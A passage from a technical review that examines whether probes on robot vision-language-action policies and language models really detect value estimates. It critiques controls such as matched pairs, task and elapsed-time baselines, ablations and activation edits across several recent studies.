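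A probe can predict failure to some extent just by recognising the task. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten longer tasks and predicted failure from the activations of its first layer. They first passed the activations through a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes each one as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary (here at most 64 out of 2,048). Logistic regression on the resulting features reached an AUROC of 0.81 over all held-out frames and 0.68 over the first 80 steps. But OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% depending on the task, and ranking the 500 attempts only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of 0.70. The early result could therefore come entirely from recognising the task, and *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* reports no baseline that uses the task alone.

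The same doubt applies to their individual features. For each feature, they took the 30 attempts in which it was most active and counted the successes. For three of the five features most associated with failure, all 30 attempts were at the same task, putting two moka pots on a stove, and only one attempt per feature succeeded. This was OpenVLA's hardest task, with a 12% success rate, so 30 random attempts at it would include three or four successes on average. With 2,048 features to search through, it is not surprising that a few had only one.

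### Elapsed time

Zhang and colleagues used two time baselines: the share of the attempt completed, $t/T$, and the share remaining, $(T-t)/T$. These add up to 1, so a linear probe can do exactly as well with either, and both have an $R^2$ of 0.03. Neither baseline measures how many steps have passed, since step 75 of a 150-step success and step 150 of a 300-step failure both have a value of 0.5.

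The step number would probably predict the label better than the share of the attempt completed. The dataset averages 223 frames per attempt, which is also the average if 43% of attempts succeed in 120 steps each and the rest run to the limit of 300. In that case, the share completed has an $R^2$ of 0.03, as in the real data, but a lookup table of the average label at each step has an $R^2$ of 0.28, largely because every frame after step 120 comes from a failure. Real successes vary in length, which would lower the lookup table's $R^2$.

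*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) compares its detector more directly with a rule based only on elapsed time. The detector, MIND, also uses a sparse autoencoder, but keeps only features whose activity matches a named fact, such as "the gripper is closing". On Pi0.5 in simulation, it reached an AUROC of 0.991, about the same as the 0.988 of a detector that used the full activations. The elapsed-time rule, which raises an alarm once an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of the successful ones, fired a median of 158 steps after the failure began. MIND fired a median of 10 steps after, so it was not just timing the attempt.

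For another policy, LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames of each attempt, where length alone gives an AUROC of 0.50. MIND reached 0.58 on lifting a pot and 0.72 on pressing a bell. In the pot task, however, 58 of the 91 failures came after both arms had grasped the pot, later than any frame the detector was scored on, so the drop from 0.99 shouldn't be attributed to removing length as a cue.

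### Matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues remove task identity and elapsed time together with a *matched-pair control*. They take two frames from the same task and the same time step whose labels differ by at least 0.20, and check whether the probe gives the higher score to the frame with the higher label. A tie counts as half right, so the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{right}} + \tfrac{1}{2} N_{\text{tie}}}{N},$$

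where $N$ is the number of pairs, $N_{\text{right}}$ the number that the probe orders correctly and $N_{\text{tie}}$ the number in which both frames get the same score.

For example, we can compare two attempts at pushing the plate, both at step 50. One succeeds after 100 steps, so its label is $0.99^{49} \approx 0.61$, and the other fails, so its label is 0. These labels are far enough apart for the pair to count. If the probe outputs 0.48 for the successful attempt and 0.31 for the failed one, the pair adds 1 to the numerator. It would add 0 if the outputs were reversed and 0.5 if they were equal. The probe cannot use the task or the step number to tell the two frames apart, because the frames share both.

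Two successful attempts can also form a pair. At step 50, an attempt that succeeds after 80 steps has a label of 0.75, and one that succeeds after 120 steps has a label of 0.50. So the accuracy also reflects how well the probe distinguishes fast successes from slow ones.

The primary probe on Pi0.5 ordered 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 92.3% for opening the middle drawer, 94.6% for pushing the plate and 95.1% for the wine rack. Across ten runs, with five random seeds for each of two layers, accuracy averaged 92.2% and ranged from 89.6% to 94.2%. The primary figure is therefore at the top of the range, but even the lowest is far above chance.

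With shuffled labels, the accuracy was close to 50%, as it would be on average for any probe. Zhang and colleagues shuffle by randomly swapping which frame of each pair counts as the better one, so a probe that orders 94% of pairs correctly will score $0.5 \times 0.94 + 0.5 \times 0.06 = 0.5$ on average. The result confirms that the scoring code works. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) applies a more informative control to a vision-language model, giving the probe a separate task with randomly shuffled labels. If the probe does well on that task, it can fit arbitrary labels, and its success on the real ones is weaker evidence about the activations.

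Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the pairs come from attempts held out of training, so the probe may have memorised its training data. Pi0.5's backbone has 2,048 coordinates, so a linear probe on it can have more weights than there are attempts in the dataset. The pairs are also far from independent, because the dataset has about 140 attempts per task and the same attempt can appear in many pairs at different time steps.

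### What else differs between two attempts

Two frames matched on task and time can still differ in everything else. If Pi0.5 usually fails when the plate starts near the edge of the table, a probe can order many pairs correctly from the plate's starting position. The starting position does affect the state value, since some positions are harder than others. But in candidate selection, all the candidates start from the same state, so the starting position cannot help choose between them.

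A stricter control would compare continuations from one saved state. Rogers and colleagues already have most of what this requires. They restored the simulator at 838 points in failed attempts and let OpenVLA continue from each, usually four times, with some randomness in its actions. From the results, they estimated each attempt's point of no return, after which at most 10% of continuations succeeded. Wherever some continuations succeed and others fail, the same procedure would produce pairs of one success and one failure with identical pasts.

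Recordings may also differ in camera, lighting or the policy in control. If most successes come from one source and most failures from another, a probe can score well by recognising the source. Pairing frames only within a source removes this shortcut. Zhang and colleagues match their pairs only on task and time step.

Recognising a failure that has already happened, such as the bottle lying on the floor, takes no foresight. In the OpenVLA attempts that Ahmed and colleagues recorded, about two thirds of the frames in failed attempts came after the failure had begun. Zhang and colleagues label every frame of a failed attempt 0, so their pairs can include frames from after the failure began.

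In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues tested how training on such frames affects a probe. They had a Gemini model watch videos of failed attempts and mark when each failure became apparent. Their probe, VLA-TuG, is a small recurrent network that takes in the activations so far. They trained one version only on frames up to the failure and another on all frames of failed attempts. The score is the share of failures that the probe flags by the marked time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so random guessing gets at most 20%.

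On LIBERO-X, a benchmark with varied tasks, the probe trained only on frames up to the failure scored 67.9% on new attempts at known tasks, while the probe trained on all frames scored 49.7%. When the test tasks required a skill missing from the training data, the scores were 39.0% and 21.6%. The scores were much closer on individual new tasks, at 40.2% and 38.4%, and on a smaller benchmark the choice of frames made little consistent difference. Still, frames from after a failure seem to be poor training data for a probe that should give early warning.

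Rogers and colleagues also tested whether the probe gives early warning of failure. They used only frames from before the point of no return and compared failures with successes at the same time steps. The AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). This rules out elapsed time and most of the effects of failure as explanations, but the probe could still be relying on task identity, which alone gives about the same AUROC.

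### Image encoders and random features

None of these controls shows that the signal depends on learning to control a robot. On new tasks, DINOv2 and CLIP, which weren't trained to control robots, reach an $R^2$ of 0.51, against 0.55 for Pi0.5 and OpenVLA, so robot training adds little. Learned visual features clearly help, since the random projection reaches only 0.39, about 70% of Pi0.5's score.

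Even the gap of 0.04 may overstate the difference, because Zhang and colleagues report the best layer for each model, and they had several layers to choose from in the robot policies but only one set of features each for DINOv2 and CLIP. On new tasks, the best features in both Pi0.5 and OpenVLA came from the part that processes images, before the instruction enters. Those features cannot reflect what the robot has been told to do, except where the scene reveals the task.

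Matched pairs could separate the models more sharply, but Zhang and colleagues report them only for Pi0.5, not for DINOv2, CLIP or the random projection. If DINOv2 also ordered 90% of the pairs correctly, that would suggest that camera images show which attempt is going better and that Pi0.5 preserves this information. If it ordered only 60% correctly, the case that the probe reads something specific to the policy would be much stronger. The comparison needs only the existing frames and another round of probe fitting.

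A linear probe can also recover a good deal of information from an untrained network. Ahmed and colleagues fitted linear probes to a copy of Pi0.5 with untrained weights, to detect facts about the scene and the robot's movements. In the backbone, the median AUROC was 0.87, against 0.998 after training. The untrained backbone still receives the image and the joint readings, and much of that information survives a random transformation in a form that a linear probe can read. In the action expert, the untrained copy scored 0.51, no better than chance, and the trained one scored at least 0.997. These probes were not trained to predict success, but the contrast suggests that the action expert is a better place than the backbone to look for information that training has made available.

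### Whether visible progress is a shortcut

Much of the difference between two matched frames is probably visible progress. In one, the plate is almost at its target, and in the other it has barely moved.

There is a good argument that this is not a shortcut. A state value is a function of the state, and the most important part of the state when pushing a plate is the plate's position, so even a perfect critic would rely on it heavily. In Murphy's three-state corridor, position completely determines value once the policy is fixed. A control that removed everything correlated with progress would therefore remove most of the value as well. A selector also benefits if the probe can identify which of 16 candidates moved the plate closer, even if that ability is called a shortcut.

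The counterargument is that value depends on who acts next, while progress does not. Two frames might both show a cup halfway to the shelf, held firmly in one and slipping in the other. Progress is the same in both, but the chance of success is different. Choosing actions by progress can even favour the wrong candidate, for instance when a quick push brings a plate nearer but leaves it wedged against another object. A probe can also estimate progress from anything that preserves the plate's position, so finding progress in a policy's activations is not evidence that the policy estimates its own chance of success.

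Pi0.5's activations make task progress easy to decode. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a linear probe trained on 50 attempts at adding a condiment and tested on 100 attempts from outside the training distribution. Its mean $R^2$ was 0.807, and its predictions were off by 0.10 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear probe on the raw observations failed, with a mean $R^2$ of about −2,600. This baseline is very easy to beat, because a weighted sum of raw inputs predicts poorly after any change in the scene. A probe on features from an encoder such as DINOv2 would have been a fairer comparison.

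*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that logistic probes on Pi0.5 begin to separate successes from failures early in an attempt. However, its curves measure time as a percentage of each attempt's length, so they compare different steps when attempts differ in length. For example, the 20% point is step 20 of a 100-step success but step 60 of a 300-step failure, so the failure may have had more time to become visible.

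A probe used to choose actions should take visible progress into account, but visible progress is weak evidence about the policy. To tell progress from value, an experimenter could match pairs on object positions as well as on task and time, or label the same states twice, once using continuations by a skilled policy and once using continuations by a clumsy one. A pure progress score would be the same in both cases, but the values would differ. Zhang and colleagues did not run either test.

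### Transfer to new tasks

A probe that relies on features specific to its training tasks should do badly on other tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, the $R^2$ for Pi0.5 falls from 0.74 on new attempts at the training tasks to 0.55 on new tasks. On CALVIN-D, another simulated benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that it fell from 0.30 to 0.04 for OpenVLA.

RobotWin was the worst case. Probes on three parts of Pi0.5 reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.87 on new attempts at known tasks, higher than any $R^2$ on LIBERO-Goal. On new tasks, the $R^2$ was between −0.78 and −0.93. An $R^2$ of −0.85 means that the probe's total squared error is 1.85 times that of always predicting the average label.

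A selector can still work when $R^2$ is negative, because scoring every candidate on a new task too high by the same amount doesn't change their order. But the rank correlations were also low, between 0.11 and 0.18. These figures pool several tasks, so the ranking within each task may be better. Matched pairs from the new tasks could show whether it is, but Zhang and colleagues report none for RobotWin. They conclude that the results do not support robust transfer between tasks.

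Evidence from failure detection is more hopeful but contradictory. The detector in *SAFE* learns from successful and failed attempts and outputs a single failure score. The paper reports state-of-the-art detection on new tasks for OpenVLA, Pi0 and a variant of Pi0, and argues that the features contain knowledge of success and failure that applies across tasks.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, argue that such probes overfit to the appearance of their training scenes, and that the policy's output actions are a better guide. Their detector uses two numbers from each action chunk. One is the disagreement between the current chunk and the previous one over the steps that both cover:

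$$\mathrm{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\left\| a_{t+i\mid t-s} - a_{t+i\mid t} \right\|^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the length of a chunk, $s$ is the number of actions the robot carries out before planning again, $D$ is the number of values in one action, and $a_{u\mid t}$ is the action for step $u$ in the plan made at step $t$. The other number is the overall size of the actions in the chunk. A robot that keeps changing its plan, or makes unusually large corrections, is more likely to be failing.

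On new tasks, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 73.8% across four combinations of policy and benchmark, using the first quarter of each attempt. A version of SAFE that Huang and colleagues trained on the same attempts averaged 64.8%. On known tasks the two were close, at 77.3% and 76.2%. The larger gap on new tasks may simply be because hesitation looks more similar across tasks than camera images do.

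However, besides the actions, ActProbe receives the elapsed time and an embedding of the instruction, which identifies the task. In a test on five kinds of household task, its AUROC averaged 76.8% with the instruction and 67.3% without it, compared with 65.7% for SAFE. Most of its lead over SAFE in that test therefore came from the instruction.

The way the early scores are computed could also reward a detector that only tracks elapsed time. Huang and colleagues take the detector's highest score in the first quarter of each attempt. If that means a quarter of the attempt's own length, an attempt that runs to the time limit has a longer window than one that succeeds quickly. A detector that output only the elapsed time would then separate failures from successes almost perfectly. ActProbe separates them much less well, so it is not just tracking time, but the comparison does not control for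 time. On a physical robot, ActProbe judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly and SAFE judged 5, while random guessing would get 12 on average.

Podolinsky and colleagues reran both detectors on their own data and got the opposite ranking. Their data came from two robot policies, Pi0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T, on the LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-X benchmarks. In half of the LIBERO-10 attempts, they hid objects from the camera to get more failures. They used the same early-detection score as for VLA-TuG.

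| Tasks missing from training | SAFE (recurrent version) | ActProbe | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, Pi0.5 | 34.9% | 26.7% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 51.2% | 30.1% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.4% | 22.7% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 41.2% | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 30.1% | 13.6% | 39.0% |

ActProbe scores lower than SAFE in every row, and close to or below chance on LIBERO-X. One possible reason for the reversal is that Huang and colleagues had 50 attempts per task, while LIBERO-X has 10. Another is that Podolinsky and colleagues count an alarm only if it comes at or before the marked failure, and erratic actions may often appear afterwards, when the robot tries to recover. It is still unclear whether actions or activations transfer better.

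In this comparison, both kinds of detector lose accuracy on new tasks when their accuracy on known tasks is well above guessing. In simulation, VLA-TuG scores between 67% and 75% on known tasks and between 39% and 48% on new ones. On a physical robot, it falls from 47.6% on known tasks to 25.8% on new ones, which is not far above guessing.

The probe may also be reading the policy's planned actions, a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues did not test. Action-based detectors work in some settings, and a policy's activations contain information about the actions it is about to output. A probe could therefore pick up hesitation or oversized movements, which are signs of trouble that can predict failure without any estimate of value. The baselines on LIBERO-Goal include the position of the robot's body but not its planned actions. Training a probe only on the action chunks and testing it on the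 same matched pairs would show how much of the 94% the planned actions can account for.

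## Whether a policy has reason to represent value, and whether it uses it

Even a probe that passed every control in the last section would show only that value information is *present* in a policy's activations. Saying that the network *computes* value is a stronger claim, because it means that some part of the network works out the estimate before any probe reads it. Saying that the network *uses* value is a further claim, which means that a different estimate would lead to a different action.

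In Murphy's three-state corridor, a linear probe can recover exact values from a network that neither computes nor uses them. Suppose we build a small network for the policy that always goes down. Its input is the agent's position, written as (1, 0, 0) in $s_1$, (0, 1, 0) in $s_2$ and (0, 0, 1) in $s_3$. A hidden layer copies the input, but the output layer does not use the copy and always outputs down, so erasing the hidden layer would not change any action. A linear probe on the hidden layer with weights 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 gives the exact value of every state, and its scores satisfy the Bellman equation. Those values are in the probe's weights, which came from the labels.

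If we add a hidden unit that outputs 0.81, 0.90 or 1.00 depending on the state, but give it no outgoing connections, the network computes value without using it. A policy that goes up from $s_1$ and down from the other two states is different, because its output layer has to read the hidden layer. Erasing the hidden layer therefore changes the policy's behaviour, even though the policy uses only position. A probe would still find value in that layer. So if erasing a "value" signal breaks a policy's behaviour, the erasure may have removed something else that the policy needed.

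### The argument from good choices

There is an intuitive case that any good policy must carry value information:

1. A capable policy picks actions with high action values, even in situations that its training did not cover.
2. It can do this only if something in the network orders the available actions by their consequences.
3. Whatever orders them in this way amounts to a representation of their action values.
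4. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so a network that has the action values has the state value too.

The second premise is doubtful for a policy trained by imitation. A person who steers a robot by remote control thinks about what could go wrong, and the robot learns the resulting movements. A rule such as "move the gripper towards the cup" then picks good actions without estimating their value, because the demonstrator has already evaluated the options. The premise is more plausible where no simple rule works, for instance when a wall forces a detour that the network has never seen.

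The third premise is too strong. Action values of 0.6 and 0.5 rank two actions in the same order as values of 0.9 and 0.1, so a network could rank actions correctly without representing how good they are.

Xu and colleagues motivate their search for value in language models with a more exact argument from *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. This objective adds to the reward a bonus for random choices, equal to a *temperature* $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities. The best policy under this objective, called *soft-optimal*, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\tau}$. Dividing each exponential by $Z(s)$, the sum of the exponentials over all actions available in $s$, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

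Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\tau} - \log Z(s),$$

and since the soft state value is $V^*(s) = \tau \log Z(s)$,

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}.$$

The log-probability of an action is therefore its advantage divided by the temperature. These advantages are never positive because $V^*$ includes the bonus for randomness, whereas ordinary advantages average to zero.

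The identity determines the differences between action values but not the state value. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, and the two actions in one state have values of 0.9 and 0.8, while the two in another state have values of 0.2 and 0.1. The policy chooses the better action with probability 0.73 in both states, although their soft values are 0.93 and 0.23. A network that only has to output action probabilities could therefore treat the two states identically.

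One can recover the missing constant from a whole attempt. If the environment is deterministic, substituting $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$ into the identity gives

$$V^*(s_t) = r_t - \tau \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Someone who knows the rewards can follow an attempt to its end and add up these terms to get the value of the starting state. So a soft-optimal policy and its reward together determine the value function, but the network doesn't need to compute this sum to act.

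The identity also fails for policies that are not soft-optimal. An imitation policy learns how often demonstrators choose each action. If half of them grasp a cup by its handle and one in twenty by its rim, the log-probabilities differ by 2.3 even if both grasps always work. Similarly, a pretrained language model gives a common word a higher probability than an equally good rare one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a reference model restores the identity in another form. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so the *change* in an action's log-probability reflects its reward. Xu and colleagues say they offer their argument as motivation, not as a rigorous proof.

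### What acting and predicting require

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) argues that the best representation for choosing actions generally differs from the best one for predicting value. "Best" here means allowing the lowest possible loss with as few distinct codes as possible.

In the paper's example, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for a correct decision than for a mistake, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor needs only two codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The critic needs a separate code for each possible value, and value depends on how many parts remain.

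Suppose a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, with no discount. With three parts left to inspect, the optimal value is 3 whether the current part is good or defective. The critic's code is therefore the same in both cases and can't determine the right action, which is opposite for the two parts. A good part calls for the same action whether three parts are left or one, so the actor's code is the same in both cases and can't determine whether the value is 3 or 1.

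This refutes the claim that good choices *require* a representation of state value. It does not show that trained actors lack one, since ordinary training does not compress a network's activations down to two codes. Garcin and colleagues therefore measured what the activations contain in agents trained on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They used mutual information,

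$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy. It measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. They compared a network whose actor and critic share a representation with one in which each has its own, using PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm.

| Information in the representation | Separate actor, change from shared | Separate critic, change from shared |
|---|---|---|
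| Observed return from the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of the table fits the assembly-line analysis, but the first row is surprising because the separate actor contains more value information than the shared network, even though it has no value loss. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data. The critic's estimates enter the actor's updates through the advantage, and they steer the policy towards situations in which the observations themselves contain more information about the return. The separate actor kept about 90% of the information available in the observations and the shared network kept 89%, so the actor had not become better at extracting it.

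The separate critic kept 94%, so an actor with no training in value prediction preserved nearly as much value information as a network trained only to predict value. The actor was selective in what it preserved, since it kept only 52% of the information about which level it was in, while the critic kept 88%. It probably kept value information because the things that determine the right move, such as a nearby enemy, also help to predict the score. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because the estimator sometimes underestimates the information in high-dimensional observations.

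Adding value information to the actor did not reliably help. An extra objective that arranges the actor's activations by differences in state value generally lowered performance. PPG, an algorithm that periodically trains the actor's representation to predict value, did better than PPO, but the gain depended on large and varied batches of data. Garcin and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. High values may occur only in certain levels, so an actor that encodes value may also encode which training level it is in. Their upper bound on the gap between returns on training levels and on new ones grows with the square root of the amount of information the actor encodes about the training level.

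### An early search in Pong

In an exploratory study, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for a representation of value in the actor of a PPO agent trained to play Pong against another agent. They fitted supervised probes to the actor's activations, using the critic's outputs as labels, and reported finding such a representation.

They also tried to find value without labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They passed each position through the network twice, once from each player's viewpoint, and trained a probe to give the two opposite scores. A second term in the loss kept the probe from scoring everything as zero. This had some success in the critic's late layers. In the actor, the probe instead tracked which side the ball was on and which it was approaching.

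Both features satisfy the symmetry perfectly, since a ball on my side is on the far side for my opponent. The symmetry narrows the search to quantities that reverse when the players swap places, and value is only one of those.

The supervised result is hard to judge because the study doesn't quantitatively compare the probe's output with either the critic's estimates or the actual returns. The labels were also poor, because the critic predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed a paddle. A probe could therefore match the critic by detecting little more than a missed ball. A reader of the study suggested a better test: move the paddle so that it misses the ball by a growing distance, and see whether the probe's output falls as expected reward would.

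### When the probe is right and the policy is wrong

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models that act over many steps represent the value of their actions and whether they use it. One task was a 5 × 5 grid maze in which the model sees only the four neighbouring cells, but its prompt keeps what it has already seen. They defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, treating unexplored cells as open, and trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves. The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop, where they estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations and trained a probe to pick the better of two products.

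On the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%. Many of the failures were loops in which a model alternated between two actions even though its observations favoured something else.

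Some of this asymmetry is built in, because the experimenters trained the probe, but not the policy, on the correct values. A probe on a separate map-reading network could produce the same pattern. Better evidence that the models compute part of the answer is that the probes still ranked moves correctly where a wall forced a detour and straight-line reasoning failed. The length of a shortest path is not a weighted sum of wall positions, so a linear probe would be unlikely to get it right unless earlier layers had already computed part of it. Fitting the same probe to the raw map would show how much those layers contribute.

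The gap between the value information a policy represents and how well it uses that information leaves room for candidate selection to help. If the policy already acted on the information perfectly, a selector that read the same information could not improve its choices.

Luo and colleagues then edited the activations to test whether the models' choices would change accordingly. Adding the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. This alone does not show that a model ignores value, because the best direction for reading a quantity from the activations can differ from the direction in which they move when that quantity changes. Suppose one coordinate contains value plus the brightness of the scene, and another contains brightness alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. When value rises naturally, only the first coordinate changes. An edit along the probe's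 direction raises the first but also lowers the second, which represents a darker scene to later layers.

Their alternative, *Natural Value Transport*, fits the movement itself. From pairs of cases with a known difference in value $\Delta v_i$ and a measured difference in activations $\Delta h_i$, it estimates

$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert^2,$$

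where $w_i$ weights the pairs. To change the values by $\delta v$, the experimenter adds $B\,\delta v$ to the activations. These edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, mainly in later layers, than random edits, edits fitted to shuffled data or edits of the same size along the probe's direction. With the probe deciding which way to push, the average WebShop reward of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

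Something that varies with value therefore influences the choice, but it may not be value itself. On the grid, the training pairs differ in whether a particular cell is blocked, so the fitted edit can contain "there is a wall above" as well as "going up is worse". Either would make the model less likely to go up.

### Removing value coordinates from a language model

Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed the coordinates their value probe relied on most. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which scores 75.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. In one layer at a time, they ranked the coordinates by the size of the probe's weights and set the top 1%, about 36 of 3,584, to zero. For comparison, they zeroed random coordinates, coordinates chosen by a probe trained to predict the next token, and coordinates chosen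 by Wanda, a pruning method based on the size of both weights and activations.

| Layer | Value probe's coordinates | Random | Next-token probe's coordinates | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on ARC's science questions from 82.2% to 66.2%. Factual recall changed little, rising 3.6 points on one benchmark and falling 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the coordinates are necessary for reasoning and specifically related to reward.

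They call this evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sampled answers might select different coordinates, and the selected coordinates overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing a coordinate whose usual value is 50 changes the activations much more than zeroing one whose usual value is 0.5, and could badly disrupt later layers whatever the coordinate represents. Their extra controls partly address this. In layer 2, zeroing coordinates chosen for extreme activations left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%, and zeroing "rogue dimensions", which dominate measures of similarity between activations, lowered it to 65.8%. Both are well above 37.0%. But these controls cover only layer 2, and the largest drops were in layers 3 and 5. Wanda's 27-point drop in layer 3 suggests that large activations do matter there.

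The contrast with factual recall also has a simpler explanation. A mathematics answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and one early error may ruin it, while a factual answer takes only a few words. Damage that slightly raises the error rate per token would produce the same contrast without any connection to reward. An accuracy of 1.2% looks more like general damage than the loss of an estimate of success, because a model that had lost only that estimate should still solve the easy problems.

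In another test, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. This changed the peaks and troughs of a later coordinate that tracks changes in expected success, while zeroing a random 20% left them mostly intact. Given how much harm zeroing 1% can do, the disruption from zeroing 20% is weak evidence of a special connection between the earlier value coordinates and the later one.

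Before any reinforcement learning, a value probe on the base model already selects many of the same coordinates as a probe on the trained model. At the 1% level, each set has 36 coordinates, and about 16 are in both. The overlap, measured as shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set, is 0.28, against 0.005 by chance. Much of this structure therefore existed before training on rewards, although coordinates with large activations would probably also persist through fine-tuning.

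### Interventions on robot policies

In Pi0.5, the value-like signal may be available in activations that the policy cannot use. The action expert reads intermediate results from each layer of the vision-language backbone. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that Pi0.5 discards the backbone's final output. Zhang and colleagues describe the activations their selector uses as the backbone's final output. If these are the same activations, editing them could not change what Pi0.5 does, even though a probe on them can help choose its actions. Earlier layers may contain the same information, and the action expert could read it there.

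Zhang and colleagues argue that the signal is "behaviorally usable" because their selector changes which action the robot carries out. This selection happens outside the network, and Pi0.5 generates the same 16 candidates with or without it.

Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of robot policies and set single features to zero while the policies performed simulated tasks. In OpenVLA, they chose features whose activity changes at recurring moments such as a grasp. Removing one of these lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random feature made almost no difference. In Pi0.5's backbone, removing a feature lowered success by no more than 3 percentage points on average, however they chose it. In its action expert, removing a feature lowered success from 96.4% to nearly zero in most cases, whether they chose it for its timing or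 for its high average activity.

They read the collapse as broad sensitivity, not as a sign that these features encode particular events. The same caution applies to ablations in language models. If removing almost any active feature ruins performance, a drop after removing a "value" feature does not show that the feature represents value. Amplifying features was more informative. Scaling one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average while still succeeding in all 30 attempts, so that feature specifically affects lift height.

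In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the action expert's activations while Pi0.5 performed one task, then substituted them for the activations in layers 16 and 17 while it faced a different scene and instruction. Pi0.5 repeated the recorded movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two before the output, so replacing their activations comes close to replacing the actions themselves. The result still shows that the late activations encode a movement to a fixed location. On a physical arm, after the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the gripper closed and released at the recorded position in all 50 attempts. A probe on these late layers may therefore be reading planned movements.

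Their tests with instructions give a clearer case of information that a model represents but often does not use. Linear probes could decode the instruction in every vision-language-action model they studied. Deleting the instruction lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, from 99.2% to 96.0% on tasks where the scene reveals the goal, and from 98.8% to 12.0% on tasks where one scene allows several goals. The network thus relies on the instruction mainly when the scene does not reveal the goal. Value could likewise affect the action only in some situations, such as when two options are close.

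Grant and colleagues also describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2026) that is more closely related to value. Pushing one layer's activations towards a subspace typical of successful attempts raised the success rates of Pi0.5 and two other policies. The policies may respond to an internal estimate of success, but it is equally possible that activations from successful attempts encode better movements and the edit made the robot move more like that.

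### What a decisive intervention would look like

A convincing test would change the value estimate, leave everything else alone and predict the resulting behaviour in advance. For a soft-optimal policy the identity above gives the prediction. If an edit raises the estimated value of action $a$ by $\delta$ and leaves that of action $b$ alone, then

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

should rise by $\delta/\tau$. Raising and lowering the estimate should have opposite effects, and a bigger edit should have a bigger effect. For other policies the size of the effect is unknown, but its direction is still a fair prediction.

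To test whether a policy uses value to choose actions, an edit has to change the estimated value of a particular action. Raising the value of the whole state adds the same amount to every action's value, so the choice should stay the same even if the policy uses value. State value could affect behaviour that depends on its level, such as whether a language model abandons an approach and starts again. If it does, lowering the state-value estimate halfway through a sound solution should make the model check or restart more often, without making its arithmetic worse. Zeroing coordinates and counting correct answers cannot test this prediction.

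The edited activations should also stay within the range that occurs naturally. One way to do this is to take two states that look the same, such as a cup held firmly and a cup about to slip, and swap only the part of the activations that the experimenter identifies with value. Equally large edits to other decodable quantities, such as progress or object positions, would serve as controls. If swapping progress had the same effect as swapping the supposed value, there would be no reason to call that part of the activations value.

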